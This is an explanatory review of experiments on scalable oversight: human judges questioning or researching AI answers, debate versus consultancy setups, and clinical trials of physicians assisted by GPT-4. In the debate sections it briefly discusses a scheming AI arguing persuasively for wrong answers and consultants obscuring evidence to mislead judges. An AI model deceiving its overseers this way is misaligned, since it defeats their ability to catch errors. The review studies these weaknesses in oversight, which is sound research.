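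An assisted person can score below the AI even if they never reject good advice, because the AI they talk to may be less accurate than the one in the AI-alone arm. The formulas for a supervisor's score assume that the AI gives the same answers in both arms. To find out where accuracy is lost, an experimenter needs to record and score what the AI told each person.

A better model can help people less than its own scores suggest. On its own, GPT-4o was on average 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama in free text, but people using GPT-4o were only 5 to 9 points more accurate than people using Llama.

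The chat still helped participants. Some answered each question alone before turning to the AI. With its help, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and abandoned only 10% of their right ones. This augmentation effect is large, even though participants using the AI still did much worse than the AI alone.

### When people know little themselves

If people in the 2022 experiment did well because they already knew many of the answers, the advantage should shrink on questions where they know almost nothing. Recchia and colleagues tested this in their Study 1, with 192 online participants. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had asked the AI the questions directly beforehand, and chose each person's four so that it had answered exactly three correctly.

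Participants gave a first answer, questioned the AI for as long as they liked and then gave a final answer. They could not use the web. The instructions included tactics that had seemed to work in the 2022 experiment, such as resetting the conversation to cross-examine the AI. Half the participants also read two arguments written by the AI, one for each answer, before chatting.

The AI was GPT-3.5. Recchia and colleagues name GPT-4 once, when introducing the study in the longer version of their paper, but they name GPT-3.5 in the methods section, in their account of how they chose the questions, and in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026.

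People alone were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. With the AI they were right 71% of the time, significantly less than the AI's 75%. Participants scored 73% if they saw the two arguments and 69% if they did not. Only the group that did not see the arguments scored significantly below the AI, but the two groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence that the arguments helped.

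The know-or-defer formula gives 77.5% here, because people knew only about a tenth of the answers (k = (0.55 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.1). The assisted participants fell more than 6 points short of that, whereas those on MMLU had roughly matched the formula.

Splitting the answers by whether the AI was right shows where they lost ground. Recchia and colleagues report that participants gave 72 right answers to questions the AI had got wrong. The rest follows from the overall score:

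| | AI right (576 answers) | AI wrong (192 answers) | All 768 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting every AI answer | 576 right | 0 right | 576 right (75%) |
| Assisted participants | about 473 right | 72 right | about 545 right (71%) |

The participants gained 72 right answers by departing from the AI and lost about 103. With 72 corrections, they would still have matched the AI's score if they had rejected one in eight of its right answers, but they rejected more than one in six. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 37.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing, although guessing would have scored far lower than they did on the other questions.

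Only some of the 72 corrections came from good questioning. Recchia and colleagues read the conversations and found that in 20, the AI had supported the right answer during the chat, despite having given the wrong one beforehand. In another 12, the participant had apparently clicked the wrong option by mistake, had learned nothing useful, already knew the answer or had broken the rules by consulting an outside source. In the other 40, participants had drawn out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. Counting only those 40, questioning exposed about 21% of the AI's errors.

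The AI may also have changed some answers that were originally right, so some of the 103 lost answers may have come from people following bad advice rather than rejecting good advice. Recchia and colleagues read only the conversations behind the 72 successes, so it is unknown how many losses had each cause.

Reading arguments for both answers made people less inclined to adopt the AI's view. It also made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, and didn't measurably reduce their accuracy when the AI was right. This would be valuable for oversight, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the group that saw both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall. Recchia and colleagues suggest that this is because people who confidently trust an AI that is right three times out of four will usually be right.

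The researchers also tried to pass the participants' skills on to the AI. For each participant, they showed GPT-3.5 one of the person's conversations, told it to imitate the person's strategy and gave it new questions. The most successful imitation raised the AI's accuracy from 75% to 84.9% on 72 questions, although some of this gain was probably luck, since it was the best of 192 attempts. The participant it imitated had held unusually long conversations that led the AI to reconsider its first answer. The gain may therefore have come mostly from giving the model more room to reason, which a better prompt could do without human involvement.

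### Checking the AI with web research

Questioning an AI is a limited way to check its answers if people have nothing to compare them with. Recchia and colleagues therefore gave people web access and far more time in Study 2, their main experiment. They hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban translation over several weeks.

For each question, participants first said how likely they thought each option was. They then read an answer written by GPT-4 and gave their probabilities again. Next they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without generative AI, and gave their final probabilities. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Everyone read the same written answer to each question, and these were the answers that the researchers scored.

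Half the participants also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. For example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of the verb in each answer option for the Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral.

The group without these suggestions scored 74% and the group with them scored 73%, which is not a significant difference. Participants spent about 16 hours each on research, at 20 minutes per question, but were no more accurate than if they had accepted every AI answer, which would have given them a score of 75%.

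Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions accompanying the AI's 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction. Among the first 67 participants, those who received suggestions scored slightly lower than those who didn't (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared among the other 39, who worked under revised instructions and earned $15 for each right answer. That could be because the money made people more careful, or because 39 people are too few to show such a small difference.

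### Why confidence in wrong answers rose

Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after reading it. Surprisingly, their confidence rose again on average after the research, even for wrong answers, which are the ones a supervisor needs to catch. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did help participants tell them apart to some extent.

Participants' notes suggest how this happened. Many looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing and took this as confirmation. One participant who found nothing against a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. They also suspect that verifying any single claim in the AI's answer made people more confident, even if the conclusion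 did not depend on that claim.

It is reasonable for someone to become slightly more confident in an AI's answer after looking for errors and finding none. Suppose the AI gets 75 out of 100 answers right, and research exposes one in five of its wrong answers but never casts doubt on a right one. Research would then expose five answers and leave 95, of which 75, or 79%, are right. Someone who finds nothing wrong should therefore go from 75% to 79% confidence.

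But people would have almost no confidence in the five wrong answers that were exposed. With 79% confidence in the other 20, their average would be about 63%. Sound research should thus lower people's average confidence in wrong answers, even if it rarely finds the mistake. In Study 2 the average went up, so participants probably became too confident when they found no mistake. The web pages they found on these questions may also have been misleading, and with only 12 wrong answers in the experiment, a few such questions could affect the average.

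The design can't show how much of the rise came from seeing the AI's answer first. Measuring this would require another group that did its research before seeing the answer.

### Ten people without the AI

Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the same questions without seeing the AI's answers, a result reported only in the longer version of the paper. These people scored 73%, about the same as both assisted groups. Taken at face value, this result means the AI's answers added nothing to what people could find with a search engine. Yet combining an AI that is right 75% of the time with people who are right 73% of the time should have produced considerably better results than either alone.

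Ten people are too few to support this. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the average has a margin of error of almost 9 points, so the AI's answers could have raised people's accuracy by several points or lowered it. The researchers had not planned this arm in advance and recruited the ten separately instead of assigning them at random, so the ten may have differed from the other participants in skill or motivation.

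The spread of scores is more informative than the average. Two of the ten unassisted people scored higher than all 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and two scored lower than almost all of them. The scores of people who saw the AI's answers clustered closely around 74%. Deferring to the AI could explain this pattern, because people who accept the same answers get the same score. It would help weak researchers and hold back strong ones. But the unassisted arm was so small that this explanation still needs to be tested.

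In the 2026 version, Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple methods and settings they tried, and write that their results are little evidence about the prospects of scalable oversight in general. They did not test debates with several rounds, and expert judges might resist confirmation bias better than these participants did. They also say they know of no published experiment in which an oversight method with human judges and a leading model did better than just showing people the AI's preferred answer and its argument for it.

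### Newer models and other kinds of help

Later studies tested more capable models, though often with forms of help other than open conversation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people in one condition saw an AI's top suggestions on 122 questions where confidence was low. Compared with people who had no help, they were 17 points more accurate when the AI was right and not significantly more or less accurate when it was wrong. They adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 29% of the time. In a two-choice experiment such as Recchia's, rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one, which makes supervision look easier than it is on questions with more possible answers.

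Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on almost 4,000 questions resembling real oversight work, such as recognising deceptive answers and unsafe plans. They counted the most common answer among three people as the human answer. In one form of help, people saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order and with a short reason for each. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into parts and filled in those it was confident about.

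| | People alone | With Sonnet's candidates | With Gemini's partial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy when Sonnet alone was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Accuracy when Gemini alone was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people did much worse on the questions the model got wrong and better on those it got right. Without help, they were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all questions, the cases where a human supervisor could improve on the model. With Sonnet's candidate answers, that share fell to about 7%. Even when another candidate on the list was correct, people seldom picked it over Sonnet's top choice, although they didn't know which candidate that was.

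Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design these comparisons to establish cause and effect. The assistants also had no web search, while the models had it when scored on two of the eight question sets, so some of the advice was probably worse than the models' scores suggest. People still caught fewer errors with help from either model and with either kind of help, and the pattern extended to safety judgements. When shown detailed but unsafe plans for an AI agent, people judged 90% of them correctly without help, 81% with Sonnet's help and 85% with Gemini's.

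## Experiments in which a judge hears AI arguments

People who question an AI assistant have to think of the right questions themselves. In debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI thinks of many of them for the judge. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, usually over several rounds, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which answer is right. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so that debaters trained to win will do best by arguing for the truth.

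Researchers compare debate with several simpler arrangements. Most of the experiments use questions with two possible answers, and what a judge would score by simply deferring depends on whether the AI chooses its own side:

- The judge answers unaided. There is no AI to defer to, and a judge who guesses scores 50%.
- In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer, and the judge can usually question it. The experimenters choose the side and make it the wrong one half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%.
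- In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it prefers. A judge who always agrees gets the AI's own score, which may be 90% or more.
- The judge reads one argument for each answer, as half the participants did in Recchia and colleagues' first study. As in a debate, the arguments give the judge nobody to defer to, and picking a side at random scores 50%.

A judge who always defers to an assigned consultant scores 50% by design, however much the AI knows. Suppose judges score 60% with such a consultant and 75% after a debate. Debate is 15 points better, but if the AI is right 90% of the time when asked directly, both groups did worse than they would have by accepting its direct answers.

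### Early results

Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024), and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, 2024) all compared debate with assigned consultancy. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026) summarise these studies as finding that judges were less accurate with the consultant than with debate. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

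Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. With persuasive debaters, model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 54% without debate, according to Quanta Magazine. Human judges reached 88%. Some of this gain probably came from debaters quoting the hidden story. When Kenton and colleagues gave judges and debaters the same information, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly.

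More persuasive consultants also made judges less accurate. When a consultant argues each side half the time, the judge's accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between how often the judge believes a right consultant and how often the judge believes a wrong one. A judge who believes right consultants 90% of the time and wrong ones 50% of the time is 70% accurate. If a more persuasive consultant raises those figures to 95% and 75%, accuracy falls to 60%. Roger (2024) notes in *Open Consultancy* that this gap narrowed in Khan and colleagues' experiment as they selected more strongly for persuasive arguments.

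### Letting the AI choose its side

Roger argued that researchers should use open consultancy instead of assigned consultancy as the baseline for debate. The proposal depends on a training step in which the AI picks a side and argues for it, a non-expert judge estimates the probability that this side is right, and the AI receives that probability as its reward. After training, the side the AI picks becomes the final answer, so the judge is no longer needed. If the best case for the true answer is more convincing than the best case for the false one, the AI gets the most reward by arguing for the true answer, even if it would prefer to mislead people.

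Without this training, whether the AI chooses the correct answer depends only on its honesty and knowledge. As Roger pointed out in a discussion of Kenton and colleagues' results, a judge who trusts an honest consultant gets the AI-alone score, which is the score the AI gets when someone asks it the question directly.

Open consultancy could even beat debate if judges are erratic. Suppose that judges' reactions to each argument vary randomly, and that true arguments are more convincing on average by a fifth of a standard deviation of that variation. A judge who compares the two arguments in a debate would then pick the true side only 56% of the time. A consultant that cannot predict the variation does best by always arguing for the side that is more convincing on average, which is always the true side. This calculation follows a simple model of Roger's, which assumes that an argument is equally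 convincing whether or not the judge also sees the opposing argument.

Akbir Khan, lead author of the 2024 experiment, rejected that assumption. A non-expert might accept a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational, and might equally accept a proof that it is irrational, but debate forces the judge to compare the two. If false arguments can be as convincing as true ones, a scheming AI that chooses its own side can argue for the wrong answer every time, whereas a consultant that is assigned a side argues for the right answer half the time. Roger agreed that debate would probably do better with very capable AIs, but thought only experiments could show when the interaction between arguments starts to matter.

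In the comments on Roger's post, a researcher who had used assigned consultancy also defended it. If the AI is right 90% of the time and chooses its own side, judges can score 90% by always agreeing with it, which leaves little room to see differences between methods. Assigning the AI's side at random lowers that score to 50%, making it easier to measure how much useful information each method gives the judge. This is a good reason to include assigned consultancy when comparing two ways of presenting arguments, but it doesn't justify leaving out the AI-alone arm.

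Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) criticise both kinds of consultancy in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. They argue that beating an assigned consultant shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. Results from open consultancy, in their view, depend on how truthful current models happen to be. They illustrate this with a rule called OpenTrust, under which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer over 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would beat most methods that rely on a weak judge, although it involves no oversight.

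One proposed measure is how much better an AI scores when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. If the judge gives the AI's answer a probability of 0.8 when the AI argues for the true side and 0.6 when it argues for the false side, the difference in score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, so deference earns no credit.

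In a small trial with 100 maths questions and a model as judge, debate did best on this measure, and consultancy did worse than giving the judge no arguments. The measure tests whether a method would reward honesty during training, which many developers want from oversight, but not whether the judge's final answers are more accurate than the AI's.

### Judges with opposed beliefs

In some experiments, judges answer the question before they hear any arguments, and that first answer is the baseline. Each judge serves as their own comparison, so differences in knowledge between groups matter less. Researchers can also count how many wrong answers judges corrected and how many right ones they gave up.

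In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after either a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
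|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges and sceptics both improved by about 7 points after a debate. Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges most because they scored 15 points higher after debate than after consultancy, while sceptics scored only 5 points higher. That gap is larger for mainstream judges because they did so badly with the consultant. When a consultant argued against a right answer, mainstream judges gave it up 60% of the time and sceptics 39%.

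The consultancy results also show what might happen with a more accurate AI, which would argue for the right answer more often. Across all sessions, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when the consultant argued for the wrong one. The consultant therefore moved judges about as far towards wrong answers as towards right ones.

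In the notation used earlier, *r* was 0.84 and *w* was 0.37, which puts the break-even point at an AI accuracy of 70%. These judges beat deference, which would have scored about 49%, because the experimenters had made the consultant wrong slightly more than half the time. If the consultant had been right 90% of the time and the judges had behaved the same way, they would have scored 79%, 11 points less than if they had always agreed with it. This isn't a prediction, but it shows that beating 50% is weak evidence that judges can supervise an accurate AI.

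The main results don't include GPT-4o's own verdicts on the claims. The debaters and consultants also had reference sources to cite, so part of the 7-point gain after debate may come from access to evidence rather than from the argument between the two sides.

### A baseline that started below chance

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and questions on which people had weaker opinions. It analysed decisions from 507 people on ten areas of science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy.

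Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. After the debate or consultancy, they chose between the specific statements again.

Carro and colleagues wanted about half the judges in each condition to start with the false general belief, so they randomly removed some responses where one group was too large. This balance lets an experiment measure both corrections and harm, because there would be few errors to correct if nearly everyone started out right. But the starting score then partly reflects whom the researchers kept rather than how much the public knows. The two groups were close in size in the debate condition (47 and 45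 people) but less so in the consultancy condition (48 with the true belief and 32 with the false one).

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Accuracy after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Wrong first answers corrected | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right first answers given up | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence | 58 to 68 | 57 to 73 |

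The improvement after debate was statistically significant. People who heard a consultant corrected their errors at least as often as people who heard a debate, but gave up right answers four times as often. Debate therefore did better than consultancy because people kept more of their right answers, which was also the main reason in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. Consultancy also raised confidence by 16 points without raising accuracy.

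The size of the improvement is less certain because the debate group started unusually low, while the other four conditions all started between 50% and 52%. An unusually low first score is often partly due to bad luck, so a group's next score tends to be closer to the average, an effect called regression toward the mean. The debate group's score could rise this way even if the judges learned nothing. If a debate merely unsettled some judges and made them switch answers, more would switch from wrong to right than the reverse, because more of them started out wrong.

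By a rough estimate, random switching explains only a small part of the 16-point gain in the debate condition. Of the 92 judges, 23 switched answers. If they had switched regardless of whether they were right, about 13.5 would have moved to the right answer and 9.5 to the wrong one, for a gain of about 4 points.

In two other conditions, people read the same kind of debate and answered the same question again before a group discussion. Across all three conditions, the 324 people's accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. Because this sample is larger, a gain of about 10 points is more believable than one of 16. No condition had people answer twice without reading AI arguments in between, so part of even this smaller gain could come from thinking about the question for longer.

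The direct comparison between debate and consultancy is weaker evidence than the separate before-and-after results suggest. The final scores were 57.6% for debate and 48.75% for consultancy, a difference of about 9 points with a margin of error of about 15. The groups differed more in how much their scores changed, but that is partly because the debate group started low.

### The debater's own answer

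Carro and colleagues don't report how accurately Claude Opus 4.5 answered the questions on its own. They explain in an appendix that answering correctly is only one of the skills a debater needs, since a debater on the false side must argue persuasively against what it knows. That is a fair reason not to measure debating skill by accuracy. But without the AI's own score, readers can't tell whether the judges were more accurate than the AI alone.

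Other results in the same paper suggest that they did not. Carro and colleagues also tested models as judges and asked them the questions before any debate. When not told to adopt a particular belief, five commercial models, including the older GPT-4o, scored between about 85% and 93%. Carro and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because it outperformed these models on standard benchmarks, so it would probably have scored in that range or higher. Someone who accepted GPT-4o's answers would have been right 86% of the time, while people who read a debate were right about 59% of the time.

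Hearing arguments didn't reliably help the model judges either. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% after debates (not a statistically significant drop) and from 84% to 77% after consultancies. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debates. A judge that already knows most of the answers has more right answers that a persuasive false argument could overturn than wrong answers that a true argument could correct.

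### Labelling a stronger model's answers

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) did not assign sides. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. No people took part. The aim was to produce labels that developers could use as training rewards.

In the answer-only baseline, the judge saw only the problem and the solution. In open consultancy, the stronger model also defended its solution. In debate, a critic said whether it agreed with the solution and argued for its view before the judge decided.

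Elasky and colleagues scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones. In one pairing, the stronger model solved 74% of the programming problems by itself. A judge who deferred to it by approving every solution would be about 74% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.42, because the judge would never identify a wrong solution.

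Debate beat open consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models they tested, and made no significant difference in the other two. In the pairing with the 74% solver, the researchers also changed the judge's prompt and replaced the judge, a 35-billion-parameter model, with a 122-billion-parameter model:

| What the judge saw | Smaller judge | Smaller judge, simpler prompt | Larger judge | Larger judge, simpler prompt |
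|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.788 |
| Open consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Solution and critic's first statement | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |

The advantage of debate over open consultancy shrank from 14 points to 7 with the simpler prompt, to 3 with the larger judge, and to 2 with both changes, at which point it was no longer statistically significant. The debate scores hardly moved, but the baseline scores rose because the original prompt had made the smaller judge worse at assessing solutions without a critic. In another pairing, however, the simpler prompt lowered the scores both with and without a critic.

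The critic's first statement provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge scored within 3 points of the critic, so a judge who had copied the critic's verdict would have scored about the same. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts and found that these judges usually did some checking of their own, but the scores alone don't show that the checking improved the labels. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

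## Randomised trials of doctors using language models

In the best-known randomised trial of doctors using a language model, the model's help barely raised their scores, while the model alone scored far higher. Doctors know far more about their task than the judges in most debate experiments, so they should be better able to notice when an AI is wrong. Later trials had better results. The comparison between assisted doctors and the model alone depends partly on the AI-alone arm, which researchers often added as a secondary analysis.

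### Fifty physicians and GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly divided 50 American physicians into two groups. Both groups could use their ordinary resources, such as Google and the medical reference service UpToDate, and one could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

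For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated benefit was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

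The AI-alone arm is too small to show that the physicians had an excellent adviser and ignored it. The researchers ran their prompt three times on each of the six cases, which gave 18 answers. Their analysis sensibly treated the three runs as repeated attempts by one participant, so in effect it compared 25 physicians with one additional physician. GPT-4's estimated lead over the physicians working without it was 16 points, with an interval from 2 to 30.

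That interval is for GPT-4's lead over the physicians who worked without it. The physicians who had GPT-4 scored 2 points higher, so its lead over them was about 14 points. The interval around that lead would be about as wide, so its lower end would be close to zero. GPT-4 probably did better than the physicians it was helping, but this trial alone is weak evidence of how much better.

### Who writes the prompt

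The researchers refined the AI-alone prompt over several attempts, following published advice on prompt writing, and pasted in each case together with its questions. The physicians wrote their own prompts and had no training in how to write them. Eight of the 50 had never used ChatGPT, six had used it once, and another 15 used it less than once a month.

The scores of 92% and 76% therefore involve the same model but different prompts. The physicians may have received worse answers than the researchers did, like the participants in Chang and colleagues' chat experiment. Goh and colleagues also suggest prompting as an explanation, and think training or ready-made prompts might help.

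The right prompt for the AI-alone arm depends on the question. Researchers should use the best prompt they can write if they want to know whether a human adds anything to the best available AI. To find out whether people used the AI's advice well, they need to score the replies those people actually received. Either way, they should refine the prompt on separate cases, because tuning it on the test cases will inflate the AI's score.

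The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4. Physicians earned points for each relevant finding they listed, and they spent about nine minutes on a case, including the typing. A language model can fill in every box in seconds. Some of GPT-4's lead may come from completeness rather than better diagnosis.

### The same cases with a shared prompt

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues removed most of the difference in prompting. They reused the earlier trial's cases and scoring system but gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 with prewritten instructions. The physicians only had to paste in the case, and a member of the research team showed them how.

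One group of 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its analysis, and then kept or revised their answers. The AI could also produce a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's and criticising both.

| | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
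| Everett and colleagues, AI first (means) | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second (means) | 75% | 82% | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better with the AI than without it. They also came within 2 to 5 points of the AI alone, whereas the gap was 16 points in the earlier trial. The smaller gap would be expected if poor prompting had caused much of the earlier shortfall.

Everett and colleagues credit the gains to tailoring the AI for collaboration. That may be right, but no group used the ready-made prompt without the comparison table, so the prompt alone could have caused the gains. The physicians also had more experience with AI. Only six of the 70 had never used generative AI.

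Neither baseline was a randomised arm. The 75% came from the first answers of the group that saw the AI second. It is nearly as good as a control group for judging the other group's 85%, because the physicians were randomly assigned to the two groups and these ones had not yet seen any advice. They knew that help was coming, so they may have put less effort into a first answer they could revise, but their score was close to the 74% in the earlier trial, which suggests that this made little difference. The 82% is harder to interpret because the same physicians answered twice, and some of their 7-point gain could come from answering a second time.

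The AI-alone score came from transcripts of the group that saw the AI first. The researchers randomly picked five of the AI's opening replies for each case, 30 in all. This is a better measure of the advice physicians received than a separate run with a different prompt. But the AI suggested seven next steps without ranking them, while physicians could give only three, so the graders chose to count the AI's first three, which may not have been its best.

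The published article, like the 2025 preprint, puts the AI alone at 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. It also gives a median of 89.5%, so the 90% is probably that median rounded and the 87% a mean. The physicians' scores are means, so 87% is the fairer comparison. According to the abstract, the assisted physicians did not differ significantly from the AI alone, but with 30 AI answers, the trial could easily have missed a gap of several points.

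On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions closest to patient care, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 9 points higher than those who saw it second. In the second group, reading the analysis raised these scores in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

### When the AI copies the clinician

The group that answered first was supposed to get an independent second opinion from the AI. Its instructions, which Everett and colleagues (2025) quote in the preprint, told it to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's. But the physician's answers were in the same message as the case, and a researcher running the sessions noticed that the AI seemed to be using them.

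The researchers took 29 AI analyses from each group, matched by case, and compared them with the diagnoses physicians had given before seeing any AI output. The AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases (one in 29) when the AI had not seen the physician's answers, and in 48% when it had. For next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%.

An AI that starts from the physician's list is less likely to supply the diagnosis that the physician missed. Its agreement is also weaker evidence, because it is partly repeating what it was told, and the physician may mistake this for confirmation. Amin and colleagues' model of people who count shared evidence twice applies here, except that the shared evidence is the physician's own opinion.

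The AI's list could overlap with a physician's without being wrong. It had five diagnoses, so it could include all three of the physician's and add two others, and many of the physicians' suggestions were presumably sensible. The check was also small and unplanned, and it measured similarity rather than accuracy. But the overlap does mean that the 87% score, which came from the group that saw the AI first, may not apply to the answers the AI gave the other group.

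The remedy is to have the AI produce and save its analysis before it receives the human's answer, which a separate session would allow. Instructing the model to ignore text already in its context evidently did not work.

The same problem could affect oversight experiments in which supervisors chat with the AI they are judging. If a supervisor mentions a tentative verdict, the AI may repeat it as advice. If the AI-alone arm uses a fresh session, its score won't include this effect.

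### Treatment decisions and revised answers

GPT-4 helped more in a trial about treating patients than in the first trial about diagnosing them. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025), 92 physicians worked on up to five cases that revealed information in stages. They decided, for example, what to do about an unexpected lump in a patient's lung. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it scored 35.7%. The estimated benefit was 6.5 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.2.

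The scores look low because the scoring guide listed every action that a panel of experts considered reasonable, and no one would be expected to name them all. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, based on five runs per case. The assisted physicians scored almost the same, but the interval for the difference runs from about 9 points in the AI's favour to 7 in the physicians' favour. The trial therefore shows augmentation, but not whether the physicians improved or worsened GPT-4's performance.

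The treatment and diagnosis trials may not contradict each other. Their estimated benefits were 6.5 and 2 points respectively, and the confidence intervals overlap considerably. The treatment trial was also larger, and its physicians had more room to improve.

Some of the benefit was associated with longer answers. Physicians scored about 0.3 points higher for every 100 characters they wrote, and the estimated benefit of GPT-4 fell from 6.5 to 3.7 points after the researchers adjusted for length. If GPT-4 helped by reminding physicians of useful things to write down, this adjustment understates its benefit. But the scoring guide gave credit for good suggestions and deducted nothing for bad ones, so a physician could copy everything the AI suggested without losing points for its mistakes.

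This would be a serious flaw in an oversight experiment, where the supervisor's job is to catch the AI's mistakes. One reviewer did rate the answers for potential harm, and judged that 7.7% of answers given with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those given without it could cause severe harm or death.

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians would change answers they had already given. Fifty physicians watched an actor playing a patient with chest pain and answered four multiple-choice questions before and after consulting GPT-4. They were randomly assigned to see either a white man or a Black woman as the patient. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman.

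So these physicians were willing to change their first answers. Many of the gains came on the first question, which only 12% had answered correctly on their own. The right answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, but 62% had first wanted a stress test within two to three days.

The trial can't show how well the physicians used the advice, because it had no AI-alone arm. It also had no group that answered twice without advice, and all the questions concerned a single patient.

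GPT-4 also had an advantage. The physicians had to spot a subtle abnormality themselves in the patient's electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity, but the researchers described it to GPT-4 in words because the model could not read images at the time. Goh, Bunning and colleagues think this mattered little, because the patient's risk category was the same with or without the finding. In a sandwiching experiment, though, such a description would count as expert help, which the design forbids.

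GPT-4's recommendation stayed the same through August 2023, but by May 2024 it sometimes recommended the stress test in response to the same prompts, the wrong answer that most physicians had chosen. Researchers who want to score the AI's advice therefore have to save it during the experiment, because a commercial model may have changed by the time they think of adding an AI-alone arm.

### Editing reports from a weaker AI

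In the diagnosis trials, the AI alone scored higher than the doctors. *AI-Based EMG Reporting* (Gorenshtein, Weisblat and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI that scored lower than physicians when it worked alone. The AI wrote reports on tests of the electrical activity in patients' nerves and muscles. The researchers randomly assigned 100 patients to have a physician write the report alone and 100 to have a physician check and revise the AI's draft.

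On a scale from 0 to 1, the physicians' own reports and the revised AI reports both scored 0.94, while the AI's unedited drafts scored 0.70.

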